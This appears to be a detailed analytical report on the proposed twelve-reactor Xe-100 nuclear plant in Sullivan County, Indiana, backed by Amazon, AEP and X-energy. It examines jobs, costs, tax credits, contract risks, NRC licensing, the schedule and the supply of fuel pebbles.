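The companies expect the plant to create about 1,000 construction jobs and 100 permanent ones. Infobae attributes the figures to AEP and reports them as minimums, while UA.News attributes them to Amazon and reports them as approximate.

The construction figure looks low for a nuclear project. More than 9,000 people worked at the busiest time on the two newest reactors at Vogtle, in Georgia, the last large ones that an American utility completed. Dividing workers by capacity gives a rough comparison:

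- Vogtle: 9,000 workers ÷ 2,200 MW = about 4 per MW
- Sullivan County: 1,000 workers ÷ 960 MW = about 1 per MW
- The planned Rockport gas plant: 1,200 workers ÷ 1,520 MW = about 0.8 per MW

So the companies expect to build twelve reactors with a workforce closer to a gas plant's than to a conventional nuclear plant's. X-energy hopes factory-made parts will make this possible, and building the reactors in sequence would also reduce the peak number of workers. But no one has built one of these reactors yet, and the companies have not said whether 1,000 is the peak or the average number of workers. If the work needs more people on site than expected, the county will get more jobs and the plant will cost more.

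The estimate of 100 permanent jobs is even more striking, because a conventional American nuclear plant of about 1,000 MW employs some 500 to 800 people. Filling one post around the clock takes at least four people working 40 hours a week, and about five allowing for training and holidays. If all 100 employees worked shifts, about 20 would be on site at any time to run twelve reactors, guard them, maintain them and check the pebbles. In practice some would work office hours, leaving fewer than 20 at night.

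X-energy may manage with so few employees if the NRC accepts a small control-room crew and a small guard force, and if contractors do much of the maintenance. Otherwise the plant will probably need several hundred. An extra 400 employees at $150,000 each, including benefits, would cost $60 million a year, or about $7.50 per MWh at full planned output. The extra jobs would benefit Sullivan County, and Amazon would pay for them if its contract covers the plant's costs.

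Few of the construction jobs would go to current residents, because the county has only about 21,000 people. Most workers would have to commute from Terre Haute and farther away, or move in for a few years. The permanent jobs and the tax revenue, which Amazon's Josh Weissman mentioned without giving a figure, would do more for the county in the long run.

### Reactions in the county and on the stock market

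Governor Mike Braun, whose administration has been trying to attract reactors since 2025, welcomed the project in X-energy's release, saying that it could create well-paying jobs in Sullivan County and strengthen the grid. He was the only person quoted in the release from outside the three companies. Most of the early coverage quoted the same few people and largely left out county officials, nearby residents, environmental groups and the consumer groups that have fought nuclear charges in Indiana for 40 years.

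The clearest sign of the county's attitude is its participation in the Indiana Advanced Nuclear Ready Communities Program, which the state's Office of Energy Development runs. According to TuttoTech, the program identifies places that can show concrete steps to welcome advanced nuclear power. Joining it shows that local leaders are interested, but that is far short of approving twelve reactors on a particular site, and it does not show what the neighbors think.

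X-energy lists public opposition among the risks to the project. AEP said only that it is working with state and local stakeholders. In its study of small reactors for the state, Purdue University recommended making such engagement a priority and educating people about "perceived safety and environmental concerns". Education may help with fears about radiation, but it will do less for people who object to paying for a reactor or storing its spent fuel, since they may already understand the plan.

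Investors barely reacted. On the day of the announcement, X-energy's shares were up about 2% and AEP's were down about 1% when Asianet Newsable published *X-Energy, Amazon, AEP Partner To Evaluate Feasibility Of 960 MW Nuclear Project*. AEP was down only 0.11% when RTTNews reported on it. X-energy had risen by around 10% before the market opened, TuttoTech reported, but soon lost most of that gain. Amazon's shares rose 3.75%, which can have had little to do with the Indiana plan, because the rise added at least $75 billion to the value of a company worth more than $2 trillion, far more than anyone could expect from one power plant.

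X-energy's small share-price gain makes sense because the Indiana announcement did not add to its long list of planned reactors, and that list had not stopped the shares from losing more than half their value since the spring. In October the company put its possible projects at about 11,500 MW, the same as the 144 reactors in its April prospectus. The twelve for Sullivan County evidently come out of the 64 that Amazon had already reserved. X-energy gained a site, an experienced utility and some money for studies, but no firm order.

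## What the plant could cost and who would pay for an overrun

Nobody has published a cost for the Sullivan County project. X-energy warned investors in April 2026 that its cost estimates had "limited fidelity" because the Xe-100 was only in the second of three design stages. Costs at other recent reactor projects suggest a range of about $10,000 to $20,000 per kilowatt of capacity, or about $9.6 billion to $19.2 billion for a 960 MW plant.

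### What X-energy has disclosed

X-energy's estimate dates from 2020, when the US Department of Energy chose the company for its Advanced Reactor Demonstration Program. X-energy expected to spend about $2.4 billion on designing and licensing the Xe-100 and building a fuel factory and the first four reactors. That is $7,500 per kilowatt for the 320 MW those reactors would produce, though the reactors alone should have cost less. X-energy has since told investors that the total has risen, but not by how much.

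The government agreed to pay $1.2 billion, half of the original estimate for X-energy and Dow's project, and had reimbursed $438 million by the end of 2025. Unless it raises its contribution, X-energy and Dow must cover everything above $2.4 billion. AEP, Amazon and X-energy have not announced a similar grant for the Indiana plant.

The Texas project should produce a better cost estimate. X-energy expects the project to enter final design in 2027, and Dow would make its final investment decision at the end of that stage. Dow will need a credible price by then, even if it never publishes one. The estimate should help AEP and Amazon if they decide on the Indiana plant by the end of 2029, the date reported in *Amazon finanzia una centrale nucleare da 960 MW in Indiana*.

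X-energy has disclosed a few of the smaller costs. Its graphite supplier, SGL Carbon, has an initial order worth over $100 million for the Texas plant, or more than $310 per kilowatt if the order covers only that plant's four reactors. X-energy also hopes to charge a technology fee of $50 million to $300 million for every four reactors, with early customers paying the least. For the Indiana plant's twelve reactors, the fee would total $150 million to $900 million, or roughly $160 to $940 per kilowatt.

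Two much larger figures could be mistaken for construction costs. X-energy describes a $2.3 trillion market for 494 four-reactor plants, or $4.7 billion per plant. That matches the top of the range X-energy expects to earn from each plant in fees, services and fuel over the plant's life. Amazon, X-energy and their Korean partners also aim to mobilize $50 billion, which Valve Magazine (2025) describes as support for American nuclear energy in general. Dividing that sum by Amazon's 5,000 MW goal gives $10,000 per kilowatt, but this is not a construction cost.

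### What other reactors have cost

| Project | Capacity | Earlier estimate | Latest figure | Latest cost per kilowatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vogtle 3 and 4, Georgia | 2,200 MW | About $14 billion | About $35 billion (finished 2024) | $15,900 |
| NuScale reactors for Utah utilities | 462 MW | $5.3 billion | $9.3 billion (cancelled 2023) | $20,100 |
| Darlington small reactors, Ontario | 1,200 MW | – | C$20.9 billion, about US$15 billion (approved 2025) | About $12,500 |

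These totals do not all treat inflation and interest in the same way, so the comparison is rough.

Vogtle's two reactors were seven years late. X-energy blames an incomplete design and a fixed-price contract with the builder, Westinghouse, which went bankrupt during construction. The design of the Xe-100, the reactor planned for Indiana, is also incomplete, and a fixed-price contract would protect the Indiana plant's owner only as long as the builder could afford to honor it.

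The NuScale project is the closest commercial precedent, because a young company was selling utilities a new small reactor that no one had built yet. A group of municipal utilities based in Utah planned to build six of the reactors in Idaho. Their target price for the electricity rose from $58 to $89 per MWh, even after federal subsidies. The project collapsed after costs "ballooned" and subscribers dropped out, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon unveils plans for modular nuclear plant in Washington*. The project's $9.3 billion cost was only an estimate, because construction had not started.

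Darlington probably gives the best current cost figure, because its owner, Ontario Power Generation, has an approved budget and has started building. The first 300 MW reactor is budgeted at C$6.1 billion, plus C$1.6 billion for systems that all four reactors will share. The other three are budgeted at an average of C$4.4 billion each. The reactors are water-cooled and use ordinary fuel, so they carry less technical risk than the Xe-100.

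X-energy expects its costs to fall as it builds more reactors. It notes that Vogtle's second new reactor reportedly cost about 20% less than the first, and that the Department of Energy and industry experts expect eventual savings of more than 30% for a design built many times. A 30% saving would cut $15,000 per kilowatt to $10,500. Indiana's reactors would follow four in Texas and between four and twelve in Washington, so they could get some of those savings. But the first plants are not due to start until the early 2030s, so if AEP commits to Indiana in 2029, it will do so before any Xe-100 has run.

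### From building cost to a price

To turn a building cost into a price for electricity, one can treat it like a mortgage. The owner receives the same payment every year, and by the last year those payments have returned the original money plus interest. The capital recovery formula gives the share of the building cost that the owner needs each year:

*r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)*

Here *r* is the yearly rate of return and *n* is the number of years. At 7% over 40 years, the formula gives 0.0750. The following example is illustrative, not an estimate of what AEP's plant would cost:

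- 960,000 kilowatts × $10,000 = $9.6 billion
- $9.6 billion × 0.0750 = about $720 million a year
- $720 million ÷ 8.0 million MWh = about $90 per MWh

That $90 covers only the building cost, not fuel or operation. If the owner has to recover the same money in 20 years, the yearly share rises to 0.0944 and the price to about $113.

| Cost per kilowatt | Total cost | Price over 40 years | Price over 20 years |
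|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $9.6 billion | $90 per MWh | $113 per MWh |
| $12,500 | $12.0 billion | $113 per MWh | $142 per MWh |
| $15,000 | $14.4 billion | $135 per MWh | $170 per MWh |
| $20,000 | $19.2 billion | $180 per MWh | $227 per MWh |

The interest rate matters about as much as the reactor's price. At 5%, the $90 falls to $70, and at 9% it rises to $112. A federal loan would therefore be valuable, and Tom's Hardware reported that the partners in Amazon's Washington plant were exploring one. The cost also depends on how reliably the reactors run. The table is based on reactors producing 95% of their maximum output, and at 80% the $90 rises to $107.

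The calculation also leaves out interest during construction. If AEP spent the $9.6 billion evenly over six years at 7%, interest would add about 23% and raise the price from $90 to $111 per MWh. Over nine years, about as long as China's HTR-PM took to reach the grid, interest would add about 38% and raise the price to $124. A three-year delay would therefore add $13 per MWh even if construction stayed on budget.

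In addition, X-energy expects to charge $1.56 billion to $3.125 billion to make the fuel pebbles for four reactors over 60 years, or about $10 to $20 per MWh. The customer has to buy the enriched uranium separately. At X-energy's planned burnup, one kilogram yields about 1,580 MWh of electricity, so every $10,000 in the price of a kilogram adds a little over $6 per MWh. X-energy's services, such as maintenance and training, could add another $5 to $8 per MWh. With the plant's own staff included, $35 per MWh seems a reasonable allowance for fuel and operation, though it could easily be off by $10 or $15.

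A plant costing $10,000 per kilowatt and taking six years to build would need to earn about $145 per MWh before any subsidy. At $15,000 per kilowatt, it would need about $200.

### What the tax credits are worth

The owner could choose between two federal tax credits, but could not claim both for the same plant.

The production credit pays for each MWh that the plant sells during its first ten years. X-energy estimates the credit at up to about $83 million a year for four reactors. At that rate, twelve reactors would receive up to about $249 million a year, or about $31 per MWh. At 7% interest, ten years of those payments would be worth about $1.75 billion on the day the plant opens.

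The investment credit instead refunds 30% of the eligible building cost when the plant enters service, if the owner meets federal wage and apprenticeship rules. On $9.6 billion that is up to $2.9 billion, so the investment credit looks like the better choice for an expensive reactor. If the plant's cost rose by $1 billion, federal taxpayers could pay $300 million of the increase.

The investment credit rises by 10 percentage points in an "energy community", a category that covers some former coal-mining areas and brownfield sites. Sullivan County has a good chance of qualifying. The credit rises by another 10 points if a plant uses American iron and steel and enough American-made products. That would be harder, because X-energy has reserved heavy components from Doosan in South Korea. Both additions would bring the credit to 50%, but 40% is more realistic.

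The plant gets the full credit if construction starts by the end of 2033, 75% if it starts in 2034 and half if it starts in 2035, according to the more detailed of two descriptions in X-energy's prospectus. The other description has the reduction beginning a year earlier. The plant must also enter service by the end of the fourth year after the year construction starts, unless the owner can show that the work was continuous. A decision in late 2029 would leave several years before the credit starts to shrink. Starting construction in 2035 would cost the owner about $1.4 billion in lost credit on a $9.6 billion plant, even at the basic 30% rate.

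A 30% credit on the whole cost, including interest, lowers the required price from about $145 to $113 per MWh for the cheaper plant, and from about $200 to $150 for the more expensive one.

### How this compares with other new power

Those prices are high compared with solar and gas. In June 2025 the investment bank Lazard put unsubsidized power from new American solar farms at $38 to $78 per MWh and from new combined-cycle gas plants at $48 to $109. Its range for new nuclear power was $141 to $220, close to the unsubsidized prices worked out above. The low end of the gas range is probably out of date, because gas turbines have become scarce and expensive. The solar figures leave out storage.

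Recent deals by the same companies are a better comparison. AEP's $4 billion fuel cell plant in Wyoming costs $5,700 per kilowatt. Recovering that over the 20-year contract at 7% would take about $65 per MWh, if the plant runs as steadily as X-energy hopes its reactors will. Natural gas might add $25 to $30, and maintenance would be extra. So Google may be paying around $100 per MWh for electricity that arrives in 2028.

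Amazon's $18 billion contract with Talen would average about $63 per MWh if Talen supplied the full 1,920 MW for all 17 years. Deliveries will build up gradually, so the real price must be higher, but probably still well below what a new reactor would need.

Amazon could afford the difference. An extra $50 per MWh on all the plant's output would cost it $400 million a year. By common industry estimates, an AI data-center campus that could use that output costs $40 billion or more, including its chips, which earn nothing without power. Paying the extra may be sensible, especially if the alternative is to wait. But a reactor that starts in the mid-2030s doesn't shorten the wait very much, so Amazon must also believe that power will still be scarce then, or put a high value on steady, carbon-free electricity.

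### Amazon's promise and the White House pledge

Amazon promises in X-energy's announcement to "pay our full costs", but the word "our" leaves some room for argument. If Amazon buys everything the plant produces, its full costs are the plant's full costs. If it buys half, it could keep its promise by paying half the plant's costs, and somebody else would have to cover the rest.

AEP described the agreements as safeguards for "customers and investors", according to RTTNews. The interests of those two groups conflict only if Amazon doesn't pay, because any money that AEP's investors then recover through electricity rates comes from customers.

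Amazon also points to the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, in which it promised the White House that it would pay the full electricity costs of its data centers, including added infrastructure, according to the German trade site etailment. Seven technology companies signed the pledge in March 2026, the American Nuclear Society reported.

The pledge is politically useful because Indiana's governor and consumer groups could cite it if Amazon tried to leave the state's households with part of the bill. But it appears to be voluntary, and a voluntary pledge does not by itself give customers the right to sue. The IURC, not the White House, sets electricity rates in Indiana, and it can hold AEP's utility to its orders and approved tariffs. To protect customers properly, the companies would have to put Amazon's promise into a contract, and the IURC would have to make that contract a condition of its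 approval.

### If the companies cancel before construction

This is the cheapest way for the project to fail and, given the history of new reactor designs, probably the most likely. The bill would cover site studies, engineering, license applications and perhaps some early payments to manufacturers. AEP and X-energy would have to pay whatever Amazon's milestone payments did not cover, and Indiana Michigan Power could ask to recover its share from customers under the state's 2025 law on development costs.

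How much of that remaining spending ratepayers would bear depends on whether Amazon must repay it, which has not been disclosed. A repayment clause like the one in AEP's Wyoming deal would leave ratepayers with little or nothing to pay. Ideally, the clause would apply no matter who cancels or why, since AEP might pull out because of a bad result from the site while Amazon was still willing to go on.

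Reserving factory space could add a little to the cost. X-energy has agreed to pay Doosan a non-refundable $12 million to reserve capacity for 16 sets of reactor components, and owes another $1.5 million for each set it fails to order on time. If twelve of those sets were meant for Indiana and all were ordered late, the fees would come to $18 million. That is far less than the cost of a half-finished reactor, so the companies can probably keep their place in the queue for some time without risking much.

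### If the plant costs more than planned

An increase from $10,000 to $15,000 per kilowatt would add $4.8 billion to the plant's cost, or $360 million a year over 40 years. Amazon would pay the increase under the contract that the companies have outlined, which would cover the plant's costs. X-energy told investors that its customers bear "nearly all" of the cost of building an Xe-100, so it does not expect to pay the increase.

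But few buyers sign a contract with no upper limit. Amazon might agree to cover costs up to, say, $12 billion and split the next $2 billion with AEP, or it might insist on a right to withdraw if the estimate passed a certain figure. The key undisclosed term is that limit. AEP's shareholders would bear any costs above it unless the IURC let the utility charge customers, which it might do if the overrun came from higher steel prices or an NRC request for a thicker wall.

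Abandoning the plant halfway would be worse. A half-built plant would produce no electricity for Amazon to buy, and its owner would get no investment tax credit, because the credit depends on the plant entering service. If the companies stopped after spending $6 billion, Amazon could owe all of it or nothing, depending on when its obligation to cover the costs begins. Marble Hill failed at about this stage. A contract that protects customers only once the reactors are running would not protect them if this plant were also abandoned.

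### If Amazon needs less power

Amazon might close a data center, find more efficient chips or have overestimated demand. That need not affect the reactors. If the contract obliges Amazon to pay even for power it doesn't use, Amazon would sell the surplus and take any loss.

If the plant needed $110 per MWh, the market price were $50, and Amazon no longer wanted half of the output, selling those 4 million MWh a year at a loss of $60 each would cost $240 million annually. If Amazon had the right to cut its purchases, AEP would face that loss instead and might ask its customers to share it. Who pays therefore depends on the size of the minimum payment and the fee for leaving early. Indiana Michigan Power's large-load settlement offers only partial protection, because its minimum payments can end long before a reactor is paid off.

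AEP's risk also depends on which company signs the contract. Amazon could easily pay $240 million a year, but large companies often buy power through subsidiaries that own very little. If such a subsidiary defaulted and its parent had not guaranteed the contract, AEP could be left with an expensive plant and nobody to collect from. The companies have not disclosed who would sign or whether the parent company would guarantee the contract.

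A surplus might benefit other customers if market prices were high. At $130 per MWh, the same 4 million MWh would bring in $80 million a year more than they cost. The contract would have to settle who keeps any profit and who bears any loss.

### If the contract ends before the plant does

The Xe-100 is planned to run for 60 years. Its first operating license can cover no more than 40 years, and the NRC can then renew it for 20 years at a time. Amazon's recent nuclear contracts run for about 17 and 20 years. If Amazon bought the Indiana plant's power for 20 years, the plant would have no guaranteed buyer for the remaining 40 years of its planned life.

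The remaining debt would depend on the payment schedule. With level payments over 40 years, most of the early payments would go toward interest, as with a mortgage. After 20 years of receiving $720 million a year, the owner of the $9.6 billion plant would still have $7.6 billion to recover, nearly 80% of the original cost. Under the straight-line depreciation that utilities normally use, the remainder would be $4.8 billion, because the buyer would have paid more in the early years. In either case, AEP's customers could owe billions of dollars when the contract meant to protect them expires.

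Amazon could remove the problem by paying off the plant before its contract ends. In the illustrative example, it would pay $113 per MWh instead of $90, or about $186 million more each year. AEP would then own a plant with no construction debt and up to 40 years left to run, and could sell the electricity for little more than the cost of fuel, staff and repairs. Amazon would presumably want something in return, such as the right to keep buying at that low price. If it got no such right, Indiana's customers could benefit greatly.

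The companies have not disclosed how long the contract lasts, how many years the price will take to recover the building cost, or who has the right to the power afterward. The contract should also cover the cost of storing the spent fuel pebbles and dismantling the twelve reactors. If Amazon contributes only for the first 20 years, later customers could pay most of that cost, even though the plant was built for Amazon.

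### How much X-energy could contribute

X-energy had about $1.8 billion of liquidity in September 2026. That is less than a fifth of the cost of a $9.6 billion plant and an eighth of the cost of a $14.4 billion one. Even if the company wanted to pay for a $4.8 billion overrun, its liquidity would cover less than 40% of it.

X-energy also needs the money for other work, including its fuel factory and the Texas reactors. It began the year with about $1.0 billion in cash and investments and raised about $1.1 billion in its stock offering. It had $1.8 billion left after nine months, so it seems to have used roughly $300 million. At that rate the remaining money would last about four and a half years, until early 2031. Spending is likely to rise as X-energy finishes the factory and the reactors, and the company has told investors that it will need to raise more.

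X-energy could still share some of the risk by guaranteeing the reactors' performance. It expects customers to ask for such guarantees, but it has no insurance covering the Xe-100's performance. If the Indiana plant produced 80% of its maximum output instead of 95%, it would lose nearly 1.3 million MWh a year, worth about $140 million at $110 per MWh. Ten years of full compensation would cost $1.4 billion, more than three-quarters of X-energy's present liquidity. A fault that cut output this much would probably also appear in Texas and Washington, so customers there would be making claims at the same time. A performance guarantee from X-energy would therefore need outside insurance or a financially stronger company behind it to be worth much to AEP.

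## Permits, fuel and decisions still needed, from November 2026

On 9 November 2026, three weeks after the Indiana announcement, the NRC issued a construction permit for four Xe-100 reactors at Dow's chemical works in Seadrift, Texas. The NRC had never approved a pebble-bed core before. Dow hasn't committed to building the reactors, but the permit helps the Sullivan County project because AEP would ask the NRC to approve the same design.

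### The Texas review

Dow wants the plant, which it calls the Long Mott Generating Station, to replace power and steam equipment nearing the end of its life. When it announced the application, Dow (2025) warned that approval could take up to 30 months, but it took a little over 19.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 31 March 2025 | Dow's subsidiary, Long Mott Energy, applies |
| 12 May 2025 | The NRC accepts the application for review |
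| 18 May 2026 | The NRC finishes its environmental review |
| October 2026 | NRC staff finish the safety evaluation |
| 9 November 2026 | The NRC issues the permit |

A 2025 presidential order limits such reviews to 18 months, which the NRC counts from the date it accepts an application. According to the dates in the NRC's *Long Mott Generating Station Xe-100 Power Reactor Application*, the agency met the limit with three days to spare. The process took 19 months from filing, which is the more useful figure for anyone planning a plant.

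Most of the time saved came from the environmental review. NRC rules normally call for a full environmental impact statement for a new power reactor, which took three to six years in past cases, according to POWER's *NRC Clears Long Mott's Environmental Review on a Faster Path*. For the Texas project, the NRC first did a shorter environmental assessment to check for significant effects. If it had found any, it would have gone on to the full statement. It found none and finished the review in under a year.

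The NRC justified the shortcut by the plant's small footprint and its location at an existing industrial site, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Long Mott Environmental Assessment Marks Progress Toward Modernized NRC Environmental Reviews* (2026). The shortcut also depended on preparation. The application included an environmental report of more than 1,000 pages, with year-long field surveys and 12 months of groundwater measurements, according to Dow's *NRC Issues Environmental Assessment with 'Finding of No Significant Impact'* (2026).

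The safety evaluation came out a month early, Kovaleski reported in *NRC issues first construction permit in 60 years for Texas reactor*. It was the NRC's first review of this kind of reactor under a newer method, in which the designer uses the likelihood and consequences of accidents to decide which ones to plan for. (The older rules developed around water-cooled reactors and the ways they fail.) The NRC also had to consider, for the first time, several advanced reactors in one plant and refueling at full power. The Indiana plant would raise the same issues.

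### What the permit leaves open

The NRC accepted the site, preliminary design and main safety criteria when it issued the permit, and it agreed that Long Mott Energy can supply the remaining technical information later. The company still needs an operating license before it can load fuel.

The operating license requires the final design, a full safety analysis, evidence about the fuel, and plans for staffing and emergencies. X-energy expects that review to take about 18 months and may apply roughly two years before the plant starts, according to *What X-Energy (XE) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* (Williams, 2026). By then the owner will have spent most of the construction money. The worst American precedent is Shoreham, on Long Island, which cost about $6 billion and never entered commercial service, largely because local officials refused to take part in its evacuation plan. A 400-meter emergency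 zone would remove most of the evacuation risk, but the owner would still spend billions before it had permission to operate the plant.

Even with the permit, Dow must still decide whether to build the plant. Clay Sell, X-energy's chief executive, expects Dow to consider a preliminary investment decision in 2027 and to start full-scale nuclear construction only after a final one. Dow will review the engineering, cost targets and assumed running costs. The design won't be complete at the preliminary decision, but X-energy intends to finish it before construction begins.

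Dow has spoken cautiously about the project. Edward Stones, the Dow vice president in charge of energy, said the company would judge it by "competitiveness, execution readiness, and capital affordability", according to BIC Magazine's *Dow secures historic permit for advanced nuclear power project in Texas*. A chemical company can make steam by burning gas, so Dow needs the reactor less than X-energy needs Dow as a customer. If Dow goes ahead, it expects to start building later this decade and to have the plant running in the early 2030s.

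X-energy (2026) told investors in August that the Department of Energy has approved the current budget period for its federal funding only through March 2027. The next approval could therefore be due before Dow has made any decision.

If Dow decides not to build its plant, X-energy could still reuse the analysis from the NRC's safety review, because it led the licensing work. But the plant planned in Washington state would become the first Xe-100, and AEP would lose the best source of evidence on what an Xe-100 costs to build. AEP might then prefer to wait, however much Amazon was willing to pay.

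### What AEP still needs

The Sullivan County project has none of the approvals it needs. Current work covers studying the site, assessing the plant's feasibility and preparing for an NRC application. Sell said the partners were still working out what information they would need to decide on the next stages.

The site work sets the earliest date for everything else because it takes a full year of seasons, however much AEP spends. AEP has to sink monitoring wells, drill for rock samples, record the weather and survey plants and animals. The NRC accepted Long Mott Energy's application for a plant in Texas with some site information based on regional data, on the understanding that the company would send site-specific data later and expected it to confirm the analysis, according to the NRC's *Long Mott Generating Station Construction Permit Application Review Status*. AEP could try to avoid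 part of the wait in the same way, but it would be taking a bigger risk, because the county's old coal mines and the nearby seismic zone could force changes to the foundations.

If Indiana Michigan Power is to own the plant, it also needs a certificate from the IURC before building it. The commission would consider whether customers need the plant, whether the cost estimate is reasonable and what the alternatives are. It would struggle to do this without a price and the terms of Amazon's contract, so the application has to come late in the process. If the owner were instead a separate company, an arrangement AEP has considered for other states, it would not ask the IURC to add the plant's cost to customers' bills.

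PJM, which runs the transmission grid across all or part of 13 states, must study how 960 MW of new supply would affect the lines around Breed. The plant's owner normally pays for any upgrades the plant makes necessary. Sell has spoken of using the site's existing PJM connection, but Breed closed in 1994 and AEP joined PJM only in 2004, so the old plant is very unlikely to have left a right to send power into PJM's system. The physical lines are still useful, though the Sycamore Riverside gas plant next door is due to start in 2029 and may use much of their spare capacity first.

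Smaller permits would follow for any work in the Wabash or discharge into it. In the last step, the owner commits the construction money, Amazon signs the purchase contract, and lenders and manufacturers accept the terms. These commitments depend on one another.

### How much of the Texas review carries over

If the design stays the same, work on the reactor itself should carry over, including the analysis of how the core sheds heat, the case for omitting a containment building, the computer codes and the method for choosing which accidents to analyze. Sell said unofficial NRC guidance pointed to reviews of 6 to 12 months for later plants. That guidance isn't a commitment, but there is a precedent.

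The NRC says its review of Hermes 2, Kairos Power's test reactor plant in Tennessee, took 10 months and used 60% fewer resources than its review of the very similar Hermes 1. That is an optimistic benchmark for Indiana, because Hermes 2 stands next to Hermes 1 and Kairos could reuse much of the earlier plant's site data as well as its design. The 10 months also cover only the staff's review. The NRC issued the permit in November 2024, about 14 months after accepting the application. It has since shortened the hearing that every construction permit requires, which it says saves two to three months, so about a year looks like a fair best case for Indiana.

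AEP will have to study geology, flooding, groundwater, weather and wildlife from scratch. It must also account for the plant's size, because the Texas review covered only four reactors and the NRC would want to know how one event might affect all twelve.

The shorter environmental review is the least certain part. Breed is former industrial land, but AEP has demolished the plant, and twelve reactors would have a larger footprint than four. TerraPower's Wyoming reactor, which is also near a coal plant, went through a full environmental impact statement, which took 18 months. If the NRC required one for Indiana, a quick safety review would save AEP very little time.

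AEP has some control over this through its choice of cooling. Dow's air-cooled plant needs little water, so the NRC did not have to consider most questions about aquatic life. It would have to consider them if the Indiana plant drew water from the Wabash. Air cooling would keep the Indiana application much closer to one the NRC has already approved.

The Washington plant's application is due first, so AEP will probably know how long a second Xe-100 review takes before it files its own.

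### A best-case schedule

The companies have not published a timetable. The timetable below assumes that each step goes about as well as a comparable step has gone elsewhere, or as well as the companies hope.

| Step | Best-case date | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Site surveys begin | January 2027 | AEP needs three months to hire contractors and start drilling |
| Application to the NRC | April 2028 | A year of data, as in Texas, and three months to finish writing |
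| NRC accepts it | Late May 2028 | Six weeks, as in Texas |
| Construction permit | Late May 2029 | 12 months, the slow end of Sell's range |
| IURC decision | November 2029 | The utility files in March 2029 and waits eight months, as it expects to for Sycamore Riverside |
| PJM agreement | End of 2029 | AEP applies by the end of 2027 and PJM takes two years |
| Final investment decision | End of 2029 | The date TuttoTech reported, with Amazon's contract ready to sign |
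| Nuclear construction begins | Spring 2030 | The owner has already cleared the site and reserved the main parts |
| Operating license | Late 2034 | The owner applies in spring 2033 and the NRC takes 18 months |
| First four reactors running | Spring 2035 | Five years to build, against nine for China's HTR-PM |
| All twelve running | Spring 2037 | One year between groups of four |

The weakest assumption is that construction will take five years. The dates for a price and a contract are only slightly more reliable. The utility would need a firm cost estimate to file with the IURC in March 2029, but X-energy has not finished designing the reactor.

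The NRC permit, by contrast, is due about seven months before it is needed. Even a six-month review would not make the first electricity arrive sooner unless the price, the contract and the PJM agreement were also ready earlier. Sell similarly named the supply chain, more than regulatory approval, as the main opportunity to shorten later projects.

The schedule would be slower if the project followed other precedents. The Washington project will have taken about 26 months to go from Amazon's funding to an NRC application, if it files on time. At that pace, AEP would apply in December 2028. An 18-month review would then end in the summer of 2030, after the reported decision date, so the owner would have to commit its money without a permit or delay the decision. If construction then took nine years, as it did for HTR-PM, the first reactors would start in 2039, the last year of Amazon's reserved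 manufacturing slots.

Waiting for parts could delay either version. The core needs a special grade of graphite. X-energy is paying its supplier, SGL Carbon, up to $8 million toward an expansion in France that would provide enough graphite for eight reactors a year by 2030. Meeting Amazon's goal alone would take enough for about seven a year. X-energy has also placed its first order for steam generator components, with Doosan and the Swedish steelmaker Alleima, according to the German stock-market article *X-Energy Aktie* (2026). These are sensible early steps for Texas, and AEP will be able to judge from the delivery times how soon it has to order.

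### From uranium to pebbles

Natural uranium is only 0.7% uranium-235, and the Xe-100 needs 15.5%. Getting from one to the other, and then into a pebble, takes several companies:

1. A mine produces uranium concentrate, and a conversion plant turns it into a gas, uranium hexafluoride.
2. An enrichment plant spins the gas in centrifuges. Molecules containing uranium-235 are slightly lighter, so each machine separates them a little, and a chain of machines repeats the step.
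3. Another plant turns the enriched gas back into a solid oxide. Few American plants can do this with HALEU.
4. A fuel factory forms the uranium into kernels, coats them in furnaces, mixes the finished grains with graphite powder and presses the mixture into pebbles.

Each kilogram of Xe-100 fuel takes about 33 kg of natural uranium, if the enrichment plant leaves 0.25% uranium-235 in its waste. Twelve reactors would therefore need about 180 tonnes of natural uranium a year. A water-cooled plant of the same output needs almost the same amount, because it uses nearly four times the weight of fuel at less than a third of the enrichment. Enriching the Xe-100's fuel takes only about a quarter more work. The difficulty is the level of enrichment the fuel needs, because almost all Western enrichment plants stop at about 5%.

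### TX-1 is slightly too small for Indiana

X-energy's subsidiary TRISO-X is building its first commercial fuel factory, TX-1, at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. It could make 700,000 pebbles a year, enough for 11 Xe-100s, according to the Department of Energy's *TRISO-X Receives NRC Special Nuclear Material License for Advanced Fuel Fabrication Facility*. Those pebbles would contain about 5 tonnes of uranium. Twelve reactors would need about 764,000 pebbles and 5.5 tonnes at the same rate, so Indiana alone would use more than TX-1 can make. (The planned burnup gives a slightly lower figure, about 5 tonnes, so X-energy may have allowed some margin.)

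The Indiana plant would also be third in line. The table is based on the Washington plant reaching its full size. It also includes the twelve reactors that X-energy and Centrica plan at Hartlepool in England, though fuel for those reactors could come from elsewhere.

| Plant | Reactors | Pebbles a year | Uranium a year | Pebbles to fill the cores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dow, Texas | 4 | 255,000 | 1.8 tonnes | 0.9 million |
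| Cascade, Washington | 12 | 764,000 | 5.5 tonnes | 2.7 million |
| Sullivan County | 12 | 764,000 | 5.5 tonnes | 2.7 million |
| All three | 28 | 1.8 million | 12.7 tonnes | 6.3 million |
| With Hartlepool | 40 | 2.5 million | 18.2 tonnes | 9.0 million |

The three American plants would need two and a half times TX-1's output every year. The first cores, shown in the last column, may be harder to supply, because each reactor has to start with a full core. Filling Indiana's twelve reactors would take nearly four years of TX-1's entire production. This estimate is somewhat high, because operators usually start a pebble bed with a mixture of fuel and plain graphite pebbles. But even with half as many fuel pebbles, TX-1 could not supply Indiana's first cores while also refueling Texas and Washington.

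X-energy is therefore designing a second factory, TX-2, on the same campus. The NRC license that TRISO-X received in early 2026 covers both factories for an initial 40 years. TX-2 would have to be about one and a half times as large as TX-1 to fuel the 17 American reactors that TX-1 couldn't, and larger still if TRISO-X sells fuel to other reactor companies, as it intends to.

TX-1 is on schedule so far. Builders finished the shell in September 2026, a year after they began raising it, and X-energy (2026) said that the interior and the fuel-making equipment come next. The company aims to complete the factory by the first half of 2028, which leaves a reasonable interval before Dow's reactors could need fuel. In the same announcement, it said that Joel Duling, the head of TRISO-X, would retire on 20 November and stay on as a part-time adviser. His deputy was to run the business until X-energy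 chose a successor. The timing is awkward because the work is moving from constructing the building to installing equipment that has to coat billions of grains correctly.

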